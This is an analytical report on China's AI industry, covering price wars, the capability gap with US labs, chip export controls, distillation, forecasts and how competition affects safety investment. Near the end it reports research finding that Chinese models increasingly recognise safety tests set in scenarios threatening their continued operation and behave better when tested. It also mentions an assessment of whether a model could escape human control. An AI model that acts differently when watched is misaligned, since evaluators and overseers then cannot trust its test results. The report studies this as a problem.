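Customers can switch AI models more easily than drivers can switch cars. Many Chinese labs accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a customer may only need to change a few lines of code. Open weights make switching easier still. In 2025, all the cloud platforms CAICT checked offered DeepSeek's open models, and 91% offered Kimi and Qwen. In 2026, CAICT found that some outside platforms ran the same model faster than its developer did.

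A lab that releases its weights can therefore find itself competing with companies that paid nothing to train the model. Moonshot tried to prevent this with Kimi K3. It published the weights under a licence that limits how large cloud companies can sell access to the model, according to Xinhua's *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세* (2026). Without such limits, Moonshot would have found it much harder to charge ¥100.

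When a lab stops training models, the industry also loses less capacity than when a polysilicon plant closes for good, because rivals can rent the chips the lab was using and anyone can keep running its open weights. If chips are scarce, the surviving labs can use the extra computing power profitably. But if chips become plentiful, lab closures will do little to end a price war, because the chips will still be available.

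Local protection is weaker for labs than it was for solar manufacturers. A lab employs far fewer people than a factory, so a mayor has less to lose if it fails. Many of the new subsidies also go to labs' customers. Shanghai's vouchers help local companies pay for computing, model use and training data, and the city's 2026 application notice requires the supplier to be unaffiliated with the buyer. These vouchers don't keep any particular lab in business, although a lab with close ties to a city might still get help in other ways.

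The greatest danger to independent labs comes from competitors with rich parent companies. Alibaba earned ¥8.97 billion from AI-related products in the first quarter of 2026, more than nine times Zhipu's total revenue for the half-year. Baidu's AI businesses earned ¥13.6 billion. Alibaba can sell a model at a loss if the customer also buys storage and computing from its cloud, and Tencent can pay for free chatbots with money from its games. BYD survived the car price war by making cars more cheaply than its rivals, but a large technology company can survive an AI price war without being the most efficient if its other businesses make enough money.

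### Fewer labs or more?

Two of the "six little tigers" have already stopped training the largest general-purpose models. 01.AI stopped in early 2025 and turned to business applications, and Baichuan now concentrates on medicine. Neither went bankrupt. A company in this industry can give up training these models, the most expensive part of the business, and keep selling products that use another company's model.

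Funding also became more concentrated in 2026. DeepSeek and Zhipu each raised several times as much in a single round as most start-ups have raised in total. But this has strengthened the leading labs without forcing any of them out of the market, so it isn't yet the kind of consolidation that ends a price war.

Meanwhile, companies from other industries are entering. The three best-known newcomers are the games company miHoYo, the phone maker Xiaomi and the food delivery company Meituan, which The Information compares to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash respectively. All three can pay for models out of their other businesses and already have millions of customers to offer them to. Xiaomi may not need its model to make a profit if it helps sell phones and cars, which probably explains how it could afford a 99% price cut.

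These newcomers push down the price of simple work, where customers already have many choices. At the frontier, they raise everyone's costs by competing with existing labs for scarce chips and experienced researchers. At the cheap end of the market, their entry has probably outweighed the departures so far, since Xiaomi followed DeepSeek's price cut in May with a deeper one. At the top, two labs have left and none of the newcomers has clearly caught up with DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu.

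### Beijing and "disorderly competition"

Beijing has warned about competition in AI but has done little to control prices. On 28 August 2025 Zhang Kailin, an official at the state planning agency, promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" and a "follow-the-crowd" approach. In February 2026, during the chatbot giveaways, the market regulator summoned seven platform companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, and told them to avoid involution in their promotions. Neither step set a minimum price for tokens, and the price cuts in May and June were among the deepest so far.

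Local governments have mainly tried to make AI cheaper for users. 证券日报网 reports that Beijing's city government plans to let small companies spend service vouchers on tokens, and that Nanjing will pay part of the token bill for companies and researchers working on AI models of the physical world. When chips are scarce, the labs will probably get some of that money by charging higher prices.

Reuters' *China backseat driving risks sending AI off course*, a commentary on Zhang's promise, argues against further intervention. It points out that planners have a poor record of picking winners in fast-changing technologies and that closer supervision could squeeze private companies such as DeepSeek, which nobody in government had expected to succeed. It also says it is unclear what worries officials beyond some wasteful investment and idle data centres.

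Events over the following year support much of this argument. Prices at the top of the market recovered without an order from Beijing, as demand increased and some labs improved their models. A ban on aggressive price cuts in May 2024 would have hit DeepSeek first, even though its low price came from a more efficient design. The case for intervention is stronger for local data centres, where public money pays for excess capacity, than for models.

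Officials would also find it difficult to decide when a token is too cheap. The cost rules that regulators issued in September 2026 are for manufacturers, whose products have fairly clear production costs. If officials counted only the cost of running a model, they would allow almost any price cut a well-run lab might want to make. If they also counted research, Zhipu would have had to charge about three times as much to sell the same number of tokens legally in the first half of 2026.

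## What does the record predict for Chinese labs at the frontier?

The record of older industries suggests that Chinese companies will do best in robots and cheap AI models, and worst in advanced chips and in training the most capable models. The record predicts price wars more reliably than technological leadership, because price wars came from the incentives of local officials, which have changed little. Technological success depended on conditions that varied from one industry to the next.

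### How reliable is a forecast from older industries?

Five of the eight industries compared earlier succeeded, but that does not give AI a five-in-eight chance. Researchers tend to study industries that became famous, so the sample leaves out many that faded without much notice. If Beijing had backed 25 industries, and the other 17 had produced neither a world leader nor a notable failure, the success rate would be 20% instead of 63%. The eight cases also overlap. Electric cars and batteries share companies, subsidies and customers, so they count as little more than one success.

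Export controls also keep Chinese AI labs from freely buying the best chips, whereas Chinese makers of solar panels, batteries and electric cars could buy foreign equipment and hire foreign experts while they caught up. The closest precedent is the chip industry, but its state funding grew while the controls tightened, so the effects of funding and controls are hard to separate.

Even forecasts that got the direction right have missed the timing by years. In 2009 the Chinese government wanted electric and other new-energy vehicles to make up about 5% of car sales by 2011. Buyers bought about 8,000 in 2011, less than 0.1% of the market, and the share did not reach 5% until about 2019. The government had assumed that subsidies could sell cars whose batteries were still expensive and weak. In 2020 it set a target of about 20% for 2025, but it underestimated how fast sales would grow once batteries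 were cheap and good, and the industry passed the target in 2022.

Forecasts for chips were too optimistic. Made in China 2025 became known for the goal of meeting 70% of the country's chip demand with domestic production by 2025. In 2020, factories in China, some foreign-owned, met only about a sixth of that demand. Planners had treated money as the main constraint, but equipment and know-how mattered more. Bernstein also seems to have overestimated how quickly Nvidia would lose market share in China.

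A recent forecast about AI models erred in the other direction. According to Fortune (2026), analysts did not expect a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 until early 2027, but Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. How close K3 came to Fable depends on the test.

### How far behind are the labs?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

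Among models released by June 2026, Epoch AI gives the best Chinese one, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, 153.2 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 161.3. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 8.1-point gap equals about seven months of progress.

That answer is rough, partly because progress comes in jumps. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed Qwen3.7-Max's score in November 2025, six months before Qwen3.7-Max came out. OpenAI took eight and a half months, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, to gain a similar number of points. But when Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones in 2026, it found an average gap of 8 points and an average lag of only four months.

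The scores are also uncertain, and Epoch's ranges for Qwen3.7-Max and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap. Converting points to months also depends on how fast the leading models improve. If the frontier sped up to 28 points a year, an 8.1-point gap would shrink from seven months to three and a half without any improvement in Chinese models.

US government tests show a similar lag. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in April. The Decoder warns that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that CAISI shows the gap widening while independent measures show it roughly constant. But CAISI and Epoch agree on V4-Pro. Epoch scores it just below GPT-5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months before V4-Pro.

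Kimi K3 briefly seemed to have closed the gap. It beat Fable 5 in a test of front-end coding, the visible parts of websites and apps, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

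The front-end ranking depends on which output people prefer, and K3 trailed some American models on harder tests. The Decoder reports that K3 solved about 39% of the most difficult problems in a mathematics benchmark, while some American models solved close to 90%. British and American government testers also found a large gap in hacking ability. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best American models. K3 never took full control of a target program in 41 attempts, while the best models did so about 20 times.

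By December, American labs had pulled further ahead. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that the ten best models on an index from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis were all American. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 points, 18 fewer than Claude Fable 5.2. The gap was 4 points in January, but Artificial Analysis has since given more weight to unpublished questions and complex agent tasks, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Recent scores are better evidence of a widening gap. In little more than a month, the top American score rose by 7 points and the top Chinese score by 1.

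Percentage gaps are even harder to interpret. Stanford's AI Index found a gap of 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. The December figures from Artificial Analysis work out to a gap of 28%. A small percentage gap in scores can also mean a large difference in error rates. If two models answer 95% and 98% of questions correctly, their scores are only about 3% apart, but the weaker model makes two and a half times as many mistakes.

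### Does the spending gap matter?

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026. At their second-quarter rate, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu would together invest about $80 billion a year, about an eighth as much. Including ByteDance would raise the Chinese total but not close the gap. According to *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, more than Alibaba plans to spend on AI over three years.

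The gap in private investment is larger still. The Next Web gives $285.9 billion for the United States and $12.4 billion for China, a ratio of 23 to 1. That count probably misses much of what Chinese state funds put in. The difference in computing power may matter most. Huxiu cites a calculation that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek.

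These ratios would suggest a much longer lag than seven or eight months. Chinese labs have kept the lag short partly because following takes less computation than leading. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took almost seven times as much computation as training DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which scores about the same, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. DeepSeek had eight more months of published research to draw on than OpenAI did. A follower can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

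In November 2026 both renting chips abroad and distillation became harder for Chinese labs. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November limits Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* that a foreign data centre now needs a licence for its American chips if it offers Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s provide. Training a large model takes far more, about 10,000 advanced chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have also become better at detecting and blocking distillation.

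The first effects have appeared. Zhipu missed its November date for GLM-5.5 partly because of the safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. It has cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The same article reports that DeepSeek's researchers put their lag at three to six months and think it could grow to nine months if they can no longer distil American models.

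### Four layers and four forecasts

The first table applies the six conditions that favoured success in older industries to four layers of the AI industry.

| Condition | Robots and applications | Low-cost open-weight models | Frontier training | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No entrenched foreign leader | Mostly met | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Modular product | Met | Mostly met | Partly met | Not met |
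| Learning through volume | Met for hardware | Partly met | Partly met | Met, but defects slow it |
| Real customers | Few for humanoids | Many, but they often pay little | Met | Met, with help from export controls |
| Competition among firms | Intense | Intense | Intense | Strong in design, weak in manufacturing |
| Access to foreign technology | Mostly met | Shrinking | Shrinking | Heavily restricted |

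The second table turns this into forecasts. The likelihoods are judgements, since eight industries are too few to calculate them from.

| Layer | Forecast | Likelihood | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and applications | Chinese companies will sell more than half of the world's humanoid robots in 2028 | 85% | Shipment counts that give them half or less |
| Low-cost open-weight models | Chinese models will get more downloads than American ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in 2027 | 75% | A higher American total for the year |
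| Frontier training | At the end of 2027, the best Chinese model's ECI score will be one that an American model reached at least six months earlier | 75% | A Chinese score that no American model had reached by the end of June 2027 |
| AI chips | Chinese suppliers will provide more than half of the AI chips sold in China in 2027, but none will match Nvidia's best chip | 80% | A share of half or less, or a Chinese chip that equals Nvidia's best in independent tests |

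### Robots and applications

Robotics already looks much like electric cars did before most of the carmakers closed. More than 200 robot companies exhibited at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Participants openly told Graylin and colleagues that the sector was in involution, and they expected it to consolidate within one to two years. In the first nine months of 2025, Chinese companies that build AI into machines raised about ¥50 billion in 610 funding rounds, by Wang's count.

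China has the right suppliers because robots share many parts with its cars, phones and batteries, but production is still small. Unitree, one of the leaders, made an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 full humanoids in 2025, with workers doing about 80% of the assembly by hand. The company expects its costs to fall by around 80% over time. If that happens, its rivals will have to find similar savings or leave the market.

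The robots' software is a greater obstacle than their hardware. Graylin considers it the real constraint and thinks chip restrictions hurt it more than any other part of the industry. Chan thinks American companies still lead in AI models for robots and in self-driving cars. If humanoids can dance but can't do useful work, they may fail to find buyers, as fuel-cell vehicles did. Chinese companies could therefore dominate a humanoid market that stays small.

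Applications that already do a useful job are more likely to succeed. The Chinese company WeRide has permits for driverless taxis in eight countries and runs more than 100 in the Middle East, according to Wang.

### Low-cost open-weight models

China faces little competition among the best open models. In July 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were the only open models to score at least 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, an informal threshold for frontier models. Counterpoint Research puts their closest Western competitor, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, at 38. The firm attributes the gap more to incentives than to ability. American labs make money by selling access to their best models, and publishing the weights would undercut those sales.

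Chinese labs may be losing their price advantage on difficult work, though their models remain cheap for simple requests. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 on the newer version of the index at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scores 42 at $5.08. A low price per token does not save money if a model needs many more tokens to finish the job.

Chinese models are likely to stay ahead in downloads because customers who want to modify a model or keep their data on their own computers will still need open weights. This forecast would most likely fail if a large American company gave away a much better model, or if Beijing restricted what Chinese labs may publish.

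### Frontier training

Training the most capable models is more like building airliners than making solar panels, because the leaders are strong and still improving quickly, and Chinese companies depend on foreign equipment. Beijing caught up in high-speed rail by making foreign companies transfer their technology in return for access to a huge market, but it has no such leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic.

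Distillation has partly substituted for those joint ventures, but without the leaders' consent. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output for training, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Anthropic said in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation.

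Yet distillation explains only part of the labs' progress. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, said Kimi K3 was too good for distillation to account for its performance. He said this even though OpenAI has an interest in blaming distillation. Chips may have mattered more. Cornelißen cites a report that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for K3's development. If so, the new limits on renting chips abroad could do more damage than the blocks on distillation.

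The forecast has a 25% chance of being wrong because enforcement could be weak, controls could loosen, training methods could become more efficient, or progress at the American frontier could slow. The chance that a Chinese model will top the ECI by the end of 2027 is much lower, perhaps 5%, because the labs would have to overcome a lead that has lasted since 2023 with less access to chips.

### AI chips

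Chinese chipmakers now have customers with few alternatives, which they lacked for years. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026, and Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 AI chips, according to Chan. Lin writes that Beijing also blocks some otherwise legal purchases of American chips by Chinese companies. Chinese chipmakers' growing share of the domestic market will therefore reflect policy as much as quality.

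The gap in quality should last longer. Graylin and colleagues cite projections from the US Congress that China will have its own equivalent of Nvidia's H200 in 2028, four years after Nvidia began selling that chip. Chinese contacts expected a usable domestic machine that prints chips with extreme ultraviolet light to take about five years. A breakthrough in that equipment would change the long-term forecast but would probably come too late to affect 2027.

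### Can China export its surplus AI?

Chinese manufacturers have often responded to overcapacity by selling abroad, and Wang thinks Chinese AI companies could do the same. Their models are already popular, accounting for about 41% of Hugging Face downloads in March 2026, according to Wang. Lin cites a study that found a share of only 17.1% for Chinese open-weight models, against 15.9% for American ones. The two figures probably cover different periods and count different models, but both put China ahead of the United States.

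Downloads are a weak measure of use. An engineer may download a model, test it once and delete it, while a large company may download one copy and use it to serve millions of people. The number of tokens processed is a better measure. In February 2026, Chinese models processed more tokens than American ones for the first time on OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many different models. OpenRouter's figures probably overstate China's position, however, because many large customers buy directly from American labs.

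Lin seems to overstate the use of Chinese models in writing that roughly 80% of American start-ups build on them. The number seems to come from an investor's estimate about start-ups that use open models, a much smaller group. Individual cases are easier to confirm. Chan told Congress that Airbnb's chief executive has said the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

A lab also gains less from a download than a carmaker gains from an exported car. In the ten-plant example, foreign orders ended the price war because they filled idle plants. A foreign company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers uses no Chinese data centre capacity and may pay the lab nothing. Only sales of tokens or finished services bring in revenue, and selling tokens requires good chips, which the labs lack.

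Even so, the labs depend increasingly on foreign customers. Graylin finds that Chinese customers pay readily for AI video but little for text and general assistants, and that foreign demand has become the main source of growth. Start-ups that want to expand abroad often resist selling shares to the Chinese state, because state ownership can put off foreign customers. This is one reason more government money might not help the labs export.

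Labs are also keeping more control over their best models. Moonshot did so through Kimi K3's licence. Alibaba went further with Qwen3.7-Max, the highest-scoring Chinese model released by June 2026, which Epoch AI lists as available only through an API.

### Might Beijing keep the best models at home?

In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. Officials had already met with large technology companies to discuss limits on foreign access to their most capable models, including unreleased ones. But lab leaders at the Shanghai conference that month said they had felt no government pressure to keep their weights private. Graylin suggests three explanations: the labs did not yet know about the plan, officials disagreed about it, or the proposed limits were narrower than the reports implied.

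China has done something similar in batteries. In July 2025 it began requiring licences to export certain technologies for making battery materials, while its companies kept selling batteries abroad. For AI, it could restrict the publication of weights but let foreigners pay for access to the models. That would protect Chinese technology and might raise the labs' revenue, since customers could no longer get the same model free.

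It would also undercut Xi's diplomacy. He promoted open-source AI in his speech at the conference, and Beijing has founded an international AI organisation with 28 other countries, most of them developing. A formal limit on publishing the best weights by the end of 2027 therefore seems unlikely, with perhaps a one-in-four chance. Even under such a limit, older and smaller models would probably remain open, so China might keep its lead in downloads.

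### Why do the experts disagree?

Published views range from a lasting American lead to a Chinese one. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes labs losing the methods they have long relied on. Chan expects export controls to slow China in the near term but not halt its progress, and thinks they may speed up its chip industry. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) emphasises that the United States has three leading labs while China has dozens of strong ones. Fedasiuk thought China had caught up by July.

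Some of these views are compatible because they concern different things. China could dominate cheap models and still be behind at the frontier, as the four forecasts imply. The remaining disagreement is about how much a lab's progress depends on the number of chips it can use.

Small differences in that assumption lead to opposite forecasts. Suppose Chinese labs start 8 points behind on the ECI and the American frontier rises 14 points a year. If efficient methods let Chinese labs gain 18 points a year, they catch up in two years. If a lack of chips holds them to 10, after two years they are 16 points, or about 14 months, behind.

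The optimists' best argument is that good ideas spread quickly among Chinese labs. For example, DeepSeek found a way to reduce the computing and memory its models need, and Zhipu adopted it. Dozens of labs publish their methods, so one lab's discovery can help all the others. Predictions that chip controls would leave China far behind also look wrong so far, since the lag has usually stayed under a year.

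With many labs, though, each gets a smaller share of scarce chips, and ten small clusters cannot do the work of one large one. Chips may matter more as AI does more of the research. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its own Claude models rose from less than 1% to 26%. If that continues, a company with more chips will be able to run more AI researchers as well as train larger models, which could widen its lead.

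The short lags of the past are also weak evidence of how Chinese labs would do without foreign chips, because the labs could still rent them. The November rule will provide a better test if the United States enforces it. Moonshot would normally release Kimi K4 in early 2027, but insiders expect mid-2027 if the company loses its overseas chips. A strong K4 in January would be modest evidence for the optimists, and the model after it will be more informative, since Moonshot could have done much of K4's training before the rule took effect.

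## What does price competition do to spending on AI safety?

Safety investment is the money, staff, compute and time before release that a lab devotes to finding and reducing the dangers of its models. A price war could reduce this investment by leaving labs with less money. Fast competition could also reduce it by putting a lab that delays a release for testing at a disadvantage, even if the lab is rich.

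A price war leaves a lab with less money, but it can also reduce the pressure to rush a release. In the earlier pricing example, a lab with a better model earned ¥14.4 million a day above its running costs, but had only 60 days before a rival matched it. Two more weeks of testing would cost the lab about ¥200 million, almost a quarter of what it could earn in those 60 days. If a price war cut its margin from ¥15 to ¥3 per million tokens, the same delay would cost only ¥40 million. Much of the pressure to hurry therefore comes from how quickly models go out of date, not from low prices.

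### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of the pressure on AI developers to hurry. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

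The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. The number e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ. Beating a rival is worth e, but only if the AI works, so the expected gain is xse/µ. Lowering safety also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of x/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) exceeds 1, they choose full safety. The table uses µ = 1.

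| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

No team gains from these cuts, because all n teams make them and each still has a 1 in n chance of winning. With five teams and an enmity of 1, a team's expected payoff is 0.04, compared with 0.2 if a rule forced all five to choose full safety. This difference is the main theoretical argument for safety rules that bind every competitor.

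The risk also depends on what teams know about capabilities. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, it rises from zero to 56% if each team knows its own capability, and to 42% if every team knows everyone's. Chinese labs that publish their weights and methods are closest to the case where every team knows everyone's capability. In that case, the leading team's safety level depends on its lead over the second, so safety is low when the lead is short. But open weights may also reduce enmity, since a lab that loses can download the winner's model and build on it.

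Some people in the labs reason the way the model assumes. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his work within a year. Liu thinks slowing down would achieve nothing because other companies' models "would develop all the same", although he was worried about his career rather than a disaster.

The model describes competition at the frontier better than competition at the cheap end of the market. In the model, companies race for a single prize, and safety work slows them down rather than costing them money. Companies that sell similar AI models for simple tasks compete mainly on price, and being first matters less to them.

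### When does dearer compute make AI safer?

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) adds a budget to the race. Each lab buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

- Performance = B × (compute for performance)^β
- Safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the lab is, while α and β measure how quickly extra compute improves safety and performance. The number θ measures how much harder a system is to keep safe as it becomes more capable. "Safety" means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. A lab's chance of winning is its share of all the labs' performance. The winner gets 1, and everyone loses d if there is a disaster.

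When the labs are identical, more expensive compute makes AI safer if θ is greater than α/β, and less safe if θ is smaller. Suppose, for example, that α and β are both 0.5 and compute becomes cheap enough for a lab to double both of its purchases. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are then multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). If θ is 0.5, the odds improve by 19%, and a 10% risk of disaster falls to about 8.5%. If θ is 1.5, they worsen by 16%, and the risk rises to about 11.7%. More expensive compute has the opposite effect in each case.

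Subsidies can reduce safety. A very large subsidy to one lab improves safety because its rivals can no longer compete, which lets the lab be more careful, but a small one may only intensify the race. Helping a lab that is slightly more cautious than its rivals can also reduce safety if they respond by taking less care. Chinese cities generally spread modest support across competing labs and their customers, which is closer to lowering the price of compute for everyone than to backing a single lab.

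Neither model includes a price war, but the second can represent one as a smaller prize. Halving the prize has the same effect on labs' choices as doubling both the price of compute and the loss from a disaster. A larger loss relative to the prize should make labs more careful, while the effect of more expensive compute depends on θ. A price war could therefore improve safety in this model.

That result does not account for bankruptcy. A lab that is about to run out of money has less to lose from a disaster, and it may lay off its safety staff even if keeping them would benefit it in the long term. Jensen and colleagues assume that labs cannot enter or leave the race, and they checked their results numerically in many cases rather than proving them. They also have no estimate of θ for real AI systems. They cite one finding that language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar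 rates as they grew, but this is not enough to tell whether more expensive compute would help.

### Did the car price war make cars less safe?

China's carmakers provide some evidence of what a price war does. In May 2025 Wei Jianjun, the chairman of Great Wall Motor, said that no industrial product could fall in price by ¥100,000 and keep its quality. Yet BYD, which led many of the cuts, increased its research spending by about 36% in 2024, to ¥54.2 billion, and by about 50% in the first half of 2025. Better technology was one way to win customers, so a price war could give a strong company a reason to spend more on research.

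But new technology can bring new dangers. In March 2025 three students died when a Xiaomi SU7 crashed in Anhui. Its driver-assistance system had been in use shortly before the crash. That September Xiaomi recalled almost 117,000 SU7s for a software update because the system might not handle some unusual situations.

The government responded to these dangers with rules for the whole industry. Within weeks of the crash, the industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what driver assistance could do and tightened control of software updates. Under a battery standard that took effect for new models in July 2026, a battery pack must not catch fire or explode for at least two hours after a cell overheats. The previous standard required a warning five minutes before a fire reached the passengers. Carmakers can no longer undercut their rivals by fitting new models with batteries that fail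 the new test.

These cases do not show that low prices made cars more dangerous. The number of recalls also depends on how many cars are on the road and how hard regulators look for faults. Carmakers were also competing on new features, including driver assistance, and not only on price.

Another weakness in the comparison with AI is that competition for customers is likely to do less for AI safety than for car safety. As Jensen and colleagues point out, few people will buy a self-driving car unless it is both capable and safe. Car buyers and their families bear much of the danger themselves. But a customer who wants a model to write software may never suffer from its ability to help someone else attack a power grid, and a criminal would prefer a model with no safeguards.

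### What Chinese labs publish

SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine releases had results published by launch. For 813, SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind.

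The 857 releases probably include many small or specialised models that few people would expect a lab to test for catastrophic risks, so the rate for leading models may be higher. But publishing results after launch is of limited use for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall the weights if the results are bad.

Disclosure, testing and spending are also different things. A company may test a model thoroughly and keep the results private, or publish the score from a cheap automated quiz. It may spend heavily on filtering political content and very little on testing whether its model can help design a weapon. The 3.6% figure shows that outsiders had almost nothing to check, but it doesn't show how many safety staff each lab employed or how much compute those staff had.

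Independent ratings have the same limitation, because they rely largely on what companies disclose. The *DeepSeek-V3* entry in the 2024 AI Agent Index lists the company's safety policies as "Unknown". In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for safety and put DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba in the D range.

Even a published pass may be misleading, because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would with real users. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes research by the Singapore firm Neo Research on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. The firm placed the models in fictional situations that threatened their goals or continued operation. Within a few months, they had gone from almost never recognising such tests to doing so nearly as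 often as American models.

Interviews provide some evidence of the labs' priorities. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance duty. Contacts close to the regulators said that in practice "safety" meant security and control of information. Labs gave little attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, and almost none to losing control of AI. They also considered the existing rules burdensome.

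If this is right, price competition is only part of the explanation. A lab that regards safety as a set of government requirements will do little more than meet them, whether its margins are 5% or 50%.

### DeepSeek's policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risks. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each kind, DeepSeek assigns an unreleased model to one of three tiers by comparing it with existing models.

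| Tier | Capability in the relevant area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and a written internal finding of a sufficient safety margin |

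DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from across the company and can invite outside experts. If the committee finds a model's remaining risk unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). DeepSeek's risk management policy covers what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards work.

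A company that runs its own model can add filters that block dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads open weights gets the model without those filters. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek must therefore test the unfiltered version of every model it plans to publish.

The tiers also have a weakness, because they depend on what rivals have released. Suppose DeepSeek builds a model that is better at hacking than any open-weight model, which puts it in L2. If Moonshot then publishes a stronger one, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, although it is no less dangerous. This makes some sense, since publishing a model adds little risk if criminals can already download a better one. But it also means one careless lab could lower the standard for DeepSeek.

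Outsiders also cannot check the safety margin, because DeepSeek only has to record it internally. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) describes the policy as the company's own framework for managing its models. 刘 doubts whether such commitments will hold when they conflict with commercial interests. The policy is too new for DeepSeek to have a record of refusing releases under it.

### Delayed and restricted releases

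Other companies have already changed how they release models. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) lists several cases from autumn 2026. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, and was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent tests of frontier risks. DeepSeek paid an outside organisation to assess whether V4-Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.

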